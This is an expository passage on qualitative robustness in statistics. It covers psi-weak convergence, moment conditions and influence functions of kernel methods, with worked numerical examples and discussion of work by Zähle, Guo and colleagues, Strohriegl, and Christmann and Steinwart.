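By Hampel's theorem, the average of any unbounded quantity is not qualitatively robust. For example, when $y$ can be arbitrarily large, the expected squared error $\int (y - f(x))^2\,dP(x, y)$ of a fixed predictor $f$ is not weakly continuous at any $P$. The same is true of the mean, the expected absolute error and the variance. Learning methods minimise averages of this kind, so it would be useful to distinguish between them.

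### Weak convergence with moments

Krätschmer and colleagues change what counts as a small change in the data. They choose a continuous function $\psi \ge 0$, called a gauge function, which has nothing to do with the $\psi$ of M-estimators. A sequence $P^{(j)}$ converges *$\psi$-weakly* to $P$ if it converges weakly and also

$$\int \psi\,dP^{(j)} \to \int \psi\,dP,$$

where all these integrals are finite. It is equivalent to require that $\int g\,dP^{(j)}$ converges to $\int g\,dP$ for every continuous $g$ that grows no faster than $\psi$. Ordinary weak convergence requires this only for bounded $g$. A suitable distance is

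$$d_\psi(P, Q) = d_{\mathrm{Pro}}(P, Q) + \left|\int \psi\,dP - \int \psi\,dQ\right|.$$

For the laboratory's five lengths and $\psi(x) = |x|$, an upward drift of 0.05 in every value gives a distance of 0.10. Typing 220 for 2.2 gives a distance of $0.2 + 43.56 = 43.76$, and typing a larger number gives a larger distance. Under this $\psi$, a gross error can now be a large change even when it affects few observations.

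The mean is continuous in this distance because $x$ grows no faster than $|x|$, but the variance is not. For example, the distribution with weight $1/n$ at $\sqrt n$ and the rest at 0 is at distance $1/n + 1/\sqrt n$ from the point mass at 0. This distance and the mean both go to zero, but the variance is $1 - 1/n$, which approaches 1 instead of 0. To make the variance continuous, we need the stricter distance with $\psi(x) = x^2$.

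### Sets of distributions with controlled tails

One can also keep the Prokhorov metric and restrict the distributions. A set $\mathcal M$ of distributions is *uniformly $\psi$-integrating* if for every $\eta > 0$ there is a cut-off $a$ such that

$$\int_{\{\psi \ge a\}} \psi\,dP \le \eta \quad \text{for all } P \in \mathcal M.$$

Values beyond the cut-off then contribute little to the average of $\psi$, whichever distribution in the set generates the data. The set is *locally* uniformly $\psi$-integrating if each $P$ in it has a cut-off that works for all distributions in the set close to $P$.

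In *A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples*, Zähle proves that weak and $\psi$-weak convergence coincide on a set exactly when the set is locally uniformly $\psi$-integrating. Controlled tails are enough because $\psi$ capped at $a$ is bounded and continuous, so its average converges under weak convergence, and for large $a$ the part above the cap adds arbitrarily little to the average, uniformly over nearby distributions in the set. So if $T$ is $\psi$-weakly continuous and the observations are independent, the estimator $T(P_n)$ is qualitatively robust on every such set, at least in Huber's version. The Prokhorov metric still measures how close the data distributions are, but the contaminated distribution must also belong to the set.

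Krätschmer and colleagues give an equivalent condition that is easier to check: whenever members of the set converge weakly to another member, their averages of $\psi$ must converge to that member's average. Exponential distributions satisfy it for $\psi(x) = |x|$, since they can only converge to an exponential distribution if their means converge. Their means can be arbitrarily large, so no single cut-off works for all of them and the local version is necessary. The larger family of gamma distributions also satisfies the condition. An analyst who assumes exponential waiting times and estimates their mean is therefore safe if the true distribution is a gamma distribution close to the assumed one.

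A bound on a higher moment gives a common cut-off. If $\int x^2\,dP \le \kappa$ for all members, then $\int_{\{|x| \ge a\}} |x|\,dP \le \kappa/a$. Such a bound also limits directly what contamination can do to the mean. Let $P$ be standard normal and $\kappa = 2$. A share $\varepsilon$ of bad data at the point $M$ must satisfy $(1 - \varepsilon) + \varepsilon M^2 \le 2$, so it shifts the mean by at most

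$$\varepsilon M = \sqrt{\varepsilon(1 + \varepsilon)}.$$

The mean's bound is 0.10 for 1% of bad data and 0.23 for 5%. The median's maximum bias at 5% is 0.066, with no restriction on the bad data. For small $\varepsilon$, the mean's bound shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, whereas the median's maximum bias shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

### Degrees of robustness

Zähle grades robustness using the gauge functions $\psi_p(x) = (1 + |x|)^p$. An estimator is $\psi_p$-robust if it is robust on every locally uniformly $\psi_p$-integrating set. This requirement is stricter for smaller $p$, because more sets qualify, and $p = 0$ gives Hampel's original notion. The average of $|x|^p$ is $\psi_p$-robust but not $\psi_q$-robust for any $q < p$. Zähle defines an estimator's *index of robustness* as one over the infimum of the exponents $p$ for which it is $\psi_p$-robust. The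 index is 1 for the mean and 1/2 for the variance.

The index describes only how fast the effect of an outlier grows with its size. Expected shortfall, a risk measure from finance, is the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of losses. With $\alpha = 5\%$, a small share of very large false losses moves expected shortfall about 20 times as far as it moves the mean. Both still have index 1, because the effect on each is proportional to the size of the false losses.

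Another weakness of Zähle's index is that, taken literally, its definition gives the median a value of zero, below the mean. The index considers a class of distributions that includes all empirical ones, such as the distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 1. The sample median is not robust there because the median is not unique. No gauge function can change this, because all the mass stays on the same two points when the shares shift slightly. Getting a sensible ranking requires leaving out distributions without a unique median. The theorem of Krätschmer and colleagues allows this, because it requires continuity only at the distributions in the chosen set.

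### Empirical risk in machine learning

Guo, Xu and Zhang (2020), in *Statistical Robustness of Empirical Risks in Machine Learning*, apply this theory to kernel methods. The estimate they study is a number, the smallest penalised average loss on the training data:

$$\vartheta_n = \min_{f \in \mathcal F} \left\{\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n L(x_i, y_i, f(x_i)) + \lambda_n \|f\|_H^2\right\}.$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is a set of functions in the Hilbert space $H$ whose norms are at most a fixed $\beta$, and $\lambda_n$ goes to zero. The corresponding functional $\vartheta(P)$ is the smallest expected loss over $\mathcal F$.

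The gauge function comes from the growth condition $L(x, y, f(x)) \le \psi(x, y)$ on the loss for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$. In a kernel space with kernel $k$, $|f(x)|$ is at most $\beta\sqrt{k(x, x)}$, so for the loss $\frac12(y - f(x))^2$ we can take $\psi(x, y) = y^2 + \beta^2 k(x, x)$. The Gaussian kernel has $k(x, x) = 1$. The polynomial kernel of degree $d$ has $k(x, x) = (\gamma\|x\|^2 + 1)^d$ with $\gamma > 0$, so $\psi$ grows like $\|x\|^{2d}$.

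Guo and colleagues use Huber's version of qualitative robustness, but they measure the distance between data sources with $d_\psi$ and restrict both sources to a set $\mathcal M$. They still compare the distributions of $\vartheta_n$ in the Prokhorov metric.

Their main theorem establishes this for continuous losses when $\mathcal M$ consists of distributions with

$$\int \psi^p\,dP \le \kappa \quad \text{for some fixed } p > 1 \text{ and } \kappa.$$

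The proof has the same structure as that of Hampel's theorem. First, $\vartheta$ is continuous in $d_\psi$. On any compact set of data points, the losses of all $f$ in $\mathcal F$ are bounded and vary at a common rate, so weak convergence makes their averages converge together. Outside the compact set, the tail of $\psi$ bounds all of them. The penalty adds at most $\lambda_n\beta^2$, which goes to zero. It remains to show that the empirical distribution approaches the true one in $d_\psi$, at a common rate for all members of $\mathcal M$. This is the *uniform Glivenko-Cantelli property*:

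$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal M} \Pr\big(d_\psi(P_n, P) \ge \eta\big) \to 0 \quad \text{for every } \eta > 0.$$

The property can fail for $p = 1$. Let $\psi(x) = |x|$, and let a distribution have mass $1/m$ at $m$ and the rest at 0. The mean of $|x|$ is 1 for every $m$. But if $m$ is much larger than $n$, a sample of size $n$ almost certainly contains only zeros, and its average is 0. So no sample size is large enough for all $m$. This failure cannot occur if the mean of $x^2$ is at most $\kappa$ for every distribution in the set, because the sample average of $|x|$ then has variance at most $\kappa/n$.

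In practice, a user has to assume that the following averages are bounded for some $p > 1$. The conditions for absolute and hinge loss follow from the same growth condition.

| Loss | Kernel | Averages that need a common bound |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | Gaussian | $\lvert y\rvert^{2p}$ |
| Squared | Linear | $\lvert y\rvert^{2p}$ and $\|x\|^{2p}$ |
| Squared | Polynomial, degree $d$ | $\lvert y\rvert^{2p}$ and $\|x\|^{2dp}$ |
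| Absolute | Gaussian | $\lvert y\rvert^{p}$ |
| Hinge, labels $\pm 1$ | Gaussian | none |

The theorem also assumes that $\psi$ grows in every direction, so with a Gaussian kernel either the inputs must be bounded or $\psi$ needs an additional term in $x$. The condition is severe for polynomial kernels. With degree 3, the bound must cover more than the sixth moment of the inputs. That moment is 15 for a standard normal input, and placing 1% of the inputs at 100 would add $10^{10}$ to it.

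A stable minimum loss does not imply a stable predictor. Suppose half the outputs are 0 and half are 1, and the method fits a constant $a$ under absolute loss. Every $a$ between 0 and 1 has the minimum expected loss, 0.5. With 1% contamination at either 0 or 1, the minimum falls only to 0.495, but the best constant becomes the contaminating value. For strongly convex losses, Guo and colleagues bound the distance between the fitted functions, but they could not turn this bound into an estimate as explicit as theirs for the minimum loss.

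That estimate uses another distance between data sources, the Fortet-Mourier metric $\zeta_q$. It is the largest difference between the two expectations of a function $g$, over all $g$ with

$$|g(z) - g(z')| \le \max(1, \|z\|, \|z'\|)^{q-1}\,\|z - z'\|.$$

If the losses of all $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfy this inequality, the distributions of $\vartheta_n$ under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $\zeta_q(P, Q)$ at every sample size. Guo and colleagues measure this difference in the Kantorovich metric, which for two point masses is the distance between the points. The bound follows from replacing the $n$ observations one at a time, because each replacement changes the average loss of any $f$, and hence the minimum, by at most $1/n$ of the change in that observation's loss. For squared loss and a linear kernel, the bound holds with $q = 2$ up to a constant that depends on $\beta$.

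This bound does not involve an unspecified $\varepsilon$, but it is useful only for small errors. For the five lengths, $\zeta_2$ is 0.10 with the drift of 0.05 and about 4,840 with the value mistyped as 220.

### What the moment conditions exclude

One objection is that a finer topology makes an estimator robust by excluding the data that would harm it. The earlier example of the mean's failure moved 0.1% of the mass of a standard normal distribution to the point 1000. The resulting distribution has a second moment of about 1001, which exceeds the bound $\kappa = 2$. The theorem still holds if a user raises $\kappa$ to 1001, but contaminating 5% of the data can then move the mean by about 7 standard deviations.

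Guo and colleagues suggest that users can examine the moment condition using the data. A sample can show that large values occur, but it can't rule them out. For example, if one observation in a million is a bad value of $10^6$, these values add $10^6$ to the second moment and 1 to the mean, yet 99.9% of samples of size 1000 contain none.

Some quantities, such as the mean, depend on the tails by definition. By the converse of Hampel's theorem, no estimator that converges to the mean for every distribution with a finite mean can be qualitatively robust on all those distributions, because its limit is not weakly continuous. This includes trimmed means that trim less and less as the sample grows. Anyone who needs a robust estimate of average income or expected loss must therefore either restrict the distributions or estimate a different quantity.

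The objection is therefore correct about gross errors, against which the $\psi$-weak theory offers little protection. If a data-entry form or a sensor limits the range of the values, the ordinary weak topology is enough. The finer $\psi$-weak topology is useful in between, when values have no fixed limit but their tails are thin, as when waiting times follow a gamma distribution instead of the assumed exponential.

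### Other statistical models

One can define robustness in the same way for any family of data sources. *A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples* uses distributions $P^\theta$ of the whole sequence of observations, where $\theta$ lies in a set with a distance. An estimator is robust on a subset $\Theta_0$ if it satisfies Hampel's condition at every $\theta$ in $\Theta_0$, with $\theta$ in place of $P$ and alternatives restricted to $\Theta_0$.

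Zähle separates two parts of the requirement. *Asymptotic robustness* requires a common $\varepsilon$ for all $n$ from some $n_0$ on, as in Huber's version. *Finite-sample robustness* requires, for each $n_0$, a common $\varepsilon$ for all $n$ up to $n_0$. An estimator is robust exactly when it has both properties. Under Hampel's choice of distance, the sample mean is finite-sample robust because it is a continuous function of the data, but it is not asymptotically robust. The rule that returns 0 or 1 from a single observation and the median from larger samples is only asymptotically robust, provided the distributions in $\Theta_0$ have unique medians.

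For a parametric model, $\theta$ can be the vector of parameters. If the data are normal with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, changing $\theta$ by $\varepsilon$ shifts the distribution of the sample mean by $\varepsilon$ for every $n$, so the sample mean is robust. Zähle obtains the same result for the usual maximum likelihood estimators in the Bernoulli, Poisson and exponential models. This kind of robustness is much weaker than Hampel's, because every permitted distribution still follows the model exactly.

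The theory also covers functionals that change with the sample size. One of Zähle's examples is the premium that an insurer charges each of $n$ policyholders, which is the expected shortfall of their total claims divided by $n$. He shows that changing the claims distribution alters this premium by at most $1/\alpha$ times the area between the old and new distribution functions. This bound does not depend on $n$, so the same $\varepsilon$ works for all sample sizes.

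### Dependent observations

Hampel's theorem assumes independent observations, but its proof uses independence mainly to show that the empirical distribution is close to the true one. Other assumptions can do this as well. One of them is *strong mixing*, which means that events far apart in time are nearly independent. The mixing coefficient $\alpha(m)$ is the largest value of

$$|\Pr(A \cap B) - \Pr(A)\Pr(B)|$$

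over events $A$ that depend on the observations up to some time and events $B$ that depend on those at least $m$ steps later. A process is strongly mixing if $\alpha(m)$ goes to zero.

Zähle considers processes whose observations all have the same distribution, called the marginal distribution. He proves that if the mixing coefficients go to zero uniformly over the permitted processes, the empirical distribution converges uniformly too. A functional that is continuous at the marginal distribution $P$ then gives an estimator that is robust against small changes in $P$. The coefficients may decrease arbitrarily slowly, because the probability of a large deviation in the average of a bounded function is at most a constant times the average of the first $n$ mixing coefficients (counting lag 0). This average goes to zero whenever the coefficients do. The result extends to $\psi$-weakly continuous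 functionals such as the mean, if the marginal distributions have controlled tails.

Only the asymptotic version of robustness can hold here, because the marginal distribution does not determine how an estimate varies in small samples. If a laboratory records every measurement twice, the marginal distribution is the same as for independent measurements, but the mean of the first two records has twice the variance. In a sample of a million, the variance of the mean is still double, but it is negligible in both cases.

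If the dependence never fades, even the asymptotic version fails. Suppose a single coin toss determines whether all observations come from a normal distribution centred at 0, with probability 0.6, or from one centred at 10. Then $\alpha(m)$ never falls below about 0.24. In large samples the median is close to 0 or close to 10, whereas with independent draws from the same marginal distribution it converges to 0.97. The two distributions of the median therefore stay far apart at every large $n$.

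Strohriegl (2018), in *On Robustness and Consistency of Support Vector Machines for non-i.i.d. Observations*, assumes directly that the empirical distribution converges. She calls a process a weak *Varadarajan process* if its empirical distributions converge to some fixed $P$ in the Prokhorov metric in probability, and a strong one if they converge almost surely. The observations need not have the same distribution. Many strongly mixing processes and many Markov chains meet this definition.

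Strohriegl proves that Hampel's theorem holds for weak Varadarajan processes with no stronger assumption on the estimator. Her definition of robustness compares the joint distributions of whole samples instead of the marginal distributions, so she needs to assume convergence only for the clean process. If all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points in a contaminated sample are within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding points in a clean one, the two empirical distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. In large samples the clean empirical distribution is close to $P$, so the contaminated one is too, and the two estimates are close because the estimator is continuous at $P$.

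If the empirical distributions do not converge, there may be no single distribution at which continuity of the estimator would help establish robustness. Suppose the estimator is the square of the median, and the true level rises by 1 with every observation. After 1,001 observations the median is about 501, and an upward error of 0.01 in all observations raises its square by about 10. After 1,000,001 observations, the same error raises it by about 10,000. The estimator is continuous at the empirical distribution for each sample size, but no single bound $\varepsilon$ on the perturbation works for all of them. If the empirical distributions converged, the median would approach some $m$, and the error would raise the estimate by about $0.02m$.

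Robustness of the bootstrap requires more assumptions. For independent observations with different distributions, Strohriegl shows that bootstrap approximations are robust if the process is a strong Varadarajan process and the data space satisfies additional conditions. For some strongly mixing processes, she assumes a compact data space and a uniformly continuous functional, and uses a block bootstrap, which resamples blocks of consecutive observations to preserve some of their dependence.

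## Influence functions of kernel methods

For a kernel method, the influence of a bad pair $z = (x, y)$ is a function whose value at an input $x'$ is the rate at which the prediction at $x'$ changes as copies of $z$ enter the data. Christmann and Steinwart's formula for this function closely resembles the one for M-estimators.

### Kernels and the penalised risk

A *kernel* is a symmetric function $k(x, x')$ of two inputs for which $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j) \ge 0$ for all inputs $x_i$ and numbers $a_i$. One can think of it as a measure of similarity. For instance, the Gaussian kernel $k(x, x') = \exp(-\gamma\|x - x'\|^2)$ equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

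Holding one argument fixed gives a function $\Phi(x) = k(\cdot, x)$, which for the Gaussian kernel is a bump of height 1 centred at $x$. The map $\Phi$ is the *feature map*. The *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* $H$ consists of all weighted sums of such functions and their limits, with an inner product that satisfies $\langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x')\rangle = k(x, x')$. It follows that

$$f(x) = \langle f, \Phi(x)\rangle \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in } H,$$

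so a prediction is linear in $f$, even if $f$ is a very curved function of $x$. The length of $\Phi(x)$ is $\sqrt{k(x,x)}$. Writing $\|k\|_\infty$ for the largest value of this length, we get $|f(x)| \le \|k\|_\infty\|f\|_H$. For the Gaussian kernel $\|k\|_\infty = 1$. The linear kernel $k(x, x') = x^\top x'$ gives the linear functions, and there $\Phi(x)$ has length $\|x\|$, which has no bound unless the inputs do.

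As before, $T(P)$ is the function in $H$ that minimises the expected loss plus the penalty $\lambda\|f\|_H^2$. We now write it as $f_{P,\lambda}$. The loss $L(y, t)$ is convex in the prediction $t$, and $\lambda > 0$ stays fixed throughout this section. Let $L'$ and $L''$ be the first and second derivatives of $L$ with respect to $t$. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$2\lambda f + E_P\big[L'(Y, f(X))\,\Phi(X)\big] = 0.$$

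The factor $\Phi(X)$ comes from differentiating $f(X) = \langle f, \Phi(X)\rangle$, in the same way that the factor $x$ appears in linear regression.

On a sample, the equation becomes $f = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(\cdot, x_i)$ with $\alpha_i = -L'(y_i, f(x_i))/(2\lambda n)$. The fitted function is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one for each training point, and the derivative of the loss determines the coefficients. Under Vapnik's insensitive loss, a point strictly within the tolerance has a coefficient of zero. The points with non-zero coefficients are the support vectors that give the method its name.

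### The influence formula

Write $G(\varepsilon, f)$ for the left side of the optimality equation when $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\delta_z$ replaces $P$:

$$G(\varepsilon, f) = 2\lambda f + (1-\varepsilon)E_P\big[L'(Y, f(X))\Phi(X)\big] + \varepsilon L'(y, f(x))\Phi(x).$$

The contaminated data lead to the function $f_\varepsilon$ that solves $G(\varepsilon, f_\varepsilon) = 0$. The implicit function theorem states that $f_\varepsilon$ is a differentiable function of $\varepsilon$ near zero if $G$ is continuously differentiable and its derivative with respect to $f$ is invertible at $\varepsilon = 0$. That derivative is the operator

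$$S = 2\lambda\,\mathrm{id} + E_P\big[L''(Y, f_{P,\lambda}(X))\,\langle\Phi(X), \cdot\,\rangle\,\Phi(X)\big].$$

Because $L$ is convex, $L'' \ge 0$, and hence $\langle g, Sg\rangle \ge 2\lambda\|g\|_H^2$ for every $g$. So $S$ is invertible, and its inverse has operator norm at most $1/(2\lambda)$. (Christmann and Steinwart instead prove invertibility from the compactness of the second term.) The penalty therefore guarantees invertibility, whereas in M-estimation we have to assume that the corresponding denominator is not zero.

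Differentiating $G(\varepsilon, f_\varepsilon) = 0$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ and solving for the derivative of $f_\varepsilon$ yields

$$\mathrm{IF}(z; T, P) = S^{-1}E_P\big[L'(Y, f_{P,\lambda}(X))\Phi(X)\big] - L'(y, f_{P,\lambda}(x))\,S^{-1}\Phi(x).$$

By the optimality equation, the first term equals $-2\lambda S^{-1}f_{P,\lambda}$. It is there because contamination takes mass away from $P$, which leaves the good data with less weight against the penalty. It does not depend on the bad pair. Only the second term does, and its size is at most $|L'(y, f_{P,\lambda}(x))|\,\|k\|_\infty/(2\lambda)$. With a bounded kernel, the influence function is therefore bounded whenever $L'$ is, that is, whenever $L$ is *Lipschitz*: changing the prediction by $u$ changes the loss by at most a constant $|L|_1$ times $|u|$. Adding the two terms gives

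$$\gamma^* \le \frac{|L|_1\,\|k\|_\infty}{\lambda}.$$

The theorem requires that the kernel be continuous and bounded, that the loss be twice differentiable, and that the loss and its derivatives not grow too fast.

The operator $S$ also determines where the influence is largest. Suppose every training input is 0, the outputs are standard normal, the kernel is Gaussian and $\lambda = 0.05$. We use the logistic loss, for which $L' = -\tanh((y - t)/2)$. By symmetry $f_{P,\lambda} = 0$. In the direction of $\Phi(0)$, $S$ equals $0.1 + 0.413$, where the first term comes from the penalty and the second from the data. A pair $(0, y)$ with a huge $y$ therefore has influence $1/0.513 = 1.95$ on the prediction at 0. If the pair's input $x is instead far from 0, only the penalty term matters. The pair's influence is then $1/0.1 = 10$ on the prediction at $x$ and almost zero on the prediction at 0.

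### Comparison with M-estimation

For an M-estimator in linear regression with Mallows weights, the influence function is $\psi(r)\,D^{-1}\,w(x)\,x$, where $r$ is the residual. The part of the kernel formula that depends on $z$ has the same three factors.

| | M-estimator with Mallows weights | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong output | $\psi(r)$ | $-L'(y, f_{P,\lambda}(x))$ |
| Effect of an unusual input | $w(x)\,x$ | $\Phi(x)$ |
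| Factor independent of the bad pair | $D^{-1}$ | $S^{-1}$ |

A Lipschitz loss limits the influence of large residuals, as a bounded $\psi$ does, and a bounded kernel limits the influence of extreme inputs, as the weights $w(x)$ do. The linear kernel, for which $\Phi(x) = x$, is unbounded and so does not limit the influence of extreme inputs.

However, the two remedies for extreme inputs have different side effects. A Mallows weight reduces the effect of an unusual pair $(x, y)$ on a coefficient vector that all predictions share. The Gaussian kernel doesn't reduce the effect, since $\Phi(x)$ has length 1 for every $x$, but confines it to predictions near $x$, where there may be no good data to counteract it.

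### Which losses bound the influence

In regression, the output $y$ can be any number, so the derivative of the squared loss, $L' = -2(y - t)$, is unbounded. Its influence function exists but is also unbounded, whatever the kernel. The logistic, absolute, insensitive, Huber and pinball losses have bounded derivatives. The pinball loss weights positive residuals by $\tau$ and negative ones by $1 - \tau$, so it estimates a conditional quantile. Among these five Lipschitz losses, only the logistic has the two derivatives that the formula requires.

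In classification the labels are $-1$ and $1$, and $f(x)$ is a score whose sign is the predicted label. Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, had already treated this case, with kernel logistic regression, support vector machines, least squares and the exponential loss of AdaBoost as examples. Here a bounded kernel bounds even the losses that grow quickly, because both the label and the score are bounded. The regularized risk of $f_{P,\lambda}$ is no larger than that of the zero function, so $\lambda\|f_{P,\lambda}\|_H^2$ is at most the expected loss at $f = 0$, which is 1 for hinge, squared and exponential loss. With a Gaussian kernel and $\lambda = 0.05$, no score can exceed $\sqrt{1/0.05} \approx 4.47$ in absolute value.

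The table gives the size of $L'$ for one example whose score is 3, first when its label is wrong ($-1$) and then when it is right ($1$). The last column gives an upper bound that holds for every example and data distribution with this kernel and $\lambda$.

| Loss | $L(y, t)$ | Wrong label | Right label | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1 - yt)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Logistic | $\ln(1 + e^{-yt})$ | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
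| Squared | $(1 - yt)^2$ | 8 | 4 | 10.9 |
| Exponential | $e^{-yt}$ | 20.1 | 0.05 | 88 |

All four losses have bounded influence in Hampel's sense, at least where the derivatives exist, but one mislabelled example can have about 20 times as much influence under exponential loss as under logistic loss. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the upper bound for exponential loss grows like $e^{1/\sqrt\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0.01$ it is about 22,000, while the bounds for hinge and logistic loss remain at 1. In classification, bounded influence is therefore a weak reason to choose a loss, and the size of the bound matters more.

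### A bound at every share of bad data

For most estimators, a finite gross-error sensitivity does not limit the effect of, say, 1% contamination. For kernel methods with a convex Lipschitz loss it does, and the loss need not have a derivative. Christmann and Steinwart prove that for every $\varepsilon$ and every $Q$ for which the expected losses are finite,

$$\|f_{(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q,\lambda} - f_{P,\lambda}\|_H \le \frac{2\,|L|_1\,\|k\|_\infty}{\lambda}\,\varepsilon.$$

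We can bound the sensitivity curve by letting $P$ be the empirical distribution, $Q$ a point mass at the added point, and $\varepsilon = 1/n$. The curve then never exceeds $2|L|_1\|k\|_\infty/\lambda$, for any dataset and any added point.

With a Gaussian kernel, a loss with Lipschitz constant 1 and $\lambda = 0.05$, the sensitivity curve is at most 40. Contamination of 1% moves the fitted function by at most 0.4 in the norm of $H$, so no prediction changes by more than 0.4.

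One can halve these figures with a short argument. Let $f$ and $f_\varepsilon$ be the functions fitted to $P$ and to $P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$, and let $h$ and $h_\varepsilon$ be the derivatives of the loss at their predictions. Subtracting the two optimality equations gives

$$2\lambda(f_\varepsilon - f) = \varepsilon\big(E_P[h\Phi] - E_Q[h\Phi]\big) + E_{P_\varepsilon}\big[(h - h_\varepsilon)\Phi\big].$$

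Now take the inner product of both sides with $f_\varepsilon - f$. The last term becomes the average of $(h - h_\varepsilon)(f_\varepsilon(X) - f(X))$. This is never positive, because the derivative of a convex loss does not decrease as the prediction rises. The bracket after $\varepsilon$ has norm at most $2|L|_1\|k\|_\infty$. Dividing by the length of $f_\varepsilon - f$ leaves

$$\|f_\varepsilon - f\|_H \le \frac{|L|_1\,\|k\|_\infty}{\lambda}\,\varepsilon.$$

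In the example, the sensitivity curve is then at most 20, and 1% contamination changes no prediction by more than 0.2. In classification, this contamination can change the predicted label only where the score was between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. The same argument works for losses with kinks if we use a suitable slope at each kink.

This bounds the maximum bias with no unspecified remainder, which is more than the general theory provides. The bound can be loose. In the example with all inputs at 0, making 1% of the outputs huge moves the prediction at 0 by only about 0.02.

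For squared loss in regression, the corresponding bound grows with the average size of the bad outputs, so it gives no protection against gross errors. For exponential loss in classification, using the bound of 88 as a Lipschitz constant bounds the change in the fitted function by 17.5 at 1% contamination. This is useless because any two fitted functions are at most 8.9 apart.

The penalty makes the method robust but also limits the size of its predictions. By the optimality equation, $\|f_{P,\lambda}\|_H$ is at most $|L|_1\|k\|_\infty/(2\lambda)$ for every data distribution, so with $|L|_1 = \|k\|_\infty = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, all predictions lie between $-10$ and $10$. If the correct outputs are near 50, the method is stable but its predictions are far too small. Because the bound holds even if all the data are bad, the estimate never breaks down, which makes the breakdown point uninformative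 here. A smaller $\lambda$ allows larger predictions but weakens the guarantee in proportion. The bound also assumes a fixed $\lambda$, so it does not cover the effect of bad data on a $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validation.

### A simulation with 101 points

Christmann and Steinwart illustrate the theory with an artificial dataset. The inputs run from $-5$ to 5 in steps of 0.1, and each output is the input plus a standard normal error. They fit the data with the insensitive loss (tolerance 0.1) and with squared loss, using a Gaussian kernel with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. On the clean data, the two losses give almost the same curve.

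They then move one point to $(-2, 100)$. The squared-loss curve changes far more than the insensitive-loss curve. At that point, where the clean curve is near $-2$, the derivative of the squared loss is about 204 in absolute value, and that of the insensitive loss is 1.

In another test, they add one, two and then three copies of the point $(100, 0)$, which lies far below the line $y = x$. With the insensitive loss and a linear kernel, the fitted line changes a great deal with the number of copies, for the same reason as with the house entered with size 200. Each bad point pulls on the slope with strength 100, while the 101 good points together pull with strength at most 255. Three bad points therefore outweigh the good ones and lower the slope from about 1 to about 0.001.

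With the Gaussian kernel, the bad points at $x = 100$ hardly change the predictions between $-5$ and 5, because $k(100, x)$ is practically zero there. However, this test of the bounded kernel is lenient, because the bad points have output 0, which a Gaussian-kernel predictor returns far from the data anyway. At $x = 100$ it predicts 0 with or without the bad points, whereas the line that generated the data gives 100.

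The last test adds both $(100, 0)$ and $(100, 100)$, and no function can fit both. Only the second point agrees with the line, but the 101 original points give no information about $x = 100$ unless one assumes a straight line. Christmann and Steinwart compare the earlier settings with $\gamma = 0.00001$ and $\lambda = 0.00005$, and get different curves. They conclude that one cannot in general hope for robust predictions where there is little or no training data, because a single added point can have a large effect if $H$ is rich enough.

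The published bound is consistent with this. At $\lambda = 0.05$, one point among 103 can change a prediction by at most $40/103 = 0.39$. At $\lambda = 0.00005$ the limit is 388, which is large enough for one point to move the curve from 0 to 100. Christmann and Steinwart chose these settings by hand to support their arguments, and each test uses one simulated dataset. The results therefore illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how often it matters.

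### Losses with kinks

The influence formula does not cover the insensitive, pinball and Huber losses, which are among the most common robust losses. The bound at a fixed share covers them, but it does not show that the limit in Hampel's definition exists. *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression* (Christmann and Van Messem, 2008) addresses this with a weaker kind of derivative.

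An ordinary derivative approximates a function by a linear map. A *Bouligand derivative* only has to be positively homogeneous: doubling the step doubles the predicted change, but reversing the step need not reverse it. The function $|t|$ has no ordinary derivative at 0, yet its Bouligand derivative there is simply $|u|$ for a step $u$. The *Bouligand influence function* of $T$ at $P$ in the direction of a distribution $Q$ is the element $B$ of $H$ for which

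$$T\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q\big) = T(P) + \varepsilon B + o(\varepsilon).$$

If the Bouligand influence function exists for $Q = \delta_z$, it equals Hampel's influence function at $z$. It adds a method of proof, since Robinson's implicit function theorem for non-smooth functions can replace the classical one.

The resulting formula has the same form as before, with Bouligand derivatives in place of ordinary ones, and the influence is bounded for a bounded kernel and a convex Lipschitz loss. The theorem has further conditions. The outputs must have a finite mean absolute value under both $P$ and $Q$, the Bouligand derivative of $G$ with respect to $f$ must satisfy a stronger form of approximation, and

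$$\lambda > \tfrac12\,\kappa_2\,\|k\|_\infty^3,$$

where $\kappa_2$ is the largest size of the second derivative of the loss. For Huber's loss $\kappa_2 = 1$, so with a Gaussian kernel $\lambda$ must exceed 0.5. This excludes the value 0.05 in the simulation and probably most values that people use. For the logistic loss $\lambda$ must exceed 0.25, although the earlier theorem covers that loss for every positive $\lambda$.

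For the insensitive and pinball losses, Christmann and Van Messem find $\kappa_2 = 0$ because these losses are piecewise linear, and the condition reduces to $\lambda > 0$. The operator $S$ in the formula is then $2\lambda\,\mathrm{id}$, which cannot be right when outputs have a positive density at a kink. In the example with all inputs at 0 and standard normal outputs, suppose the loss is now the absolute loss, which is twice the pinball loss for the median. As the prediction $t$ rises past the outputs, the average slope of the loss rises at the rate $2\varphi(0) = 0.798$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. This rate is the denominator in the influence of the median. The penalty adds 0.1, so a huge output at input 0 has an influence of $1/0.898 = 1.11$, whereas the formula with $S = 2\lambda\,\mathrm{id}$ would give 10.

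The formula can therefore hold for such losses only if outputs do not accumulate around the kinks in this way, and the theorem's stronger approximation condition must exclude the ordinary case. The influence is still bounded, because the bound at a fixed share limits the difference quotient to 20 here, and the density makes the true influence smaller.

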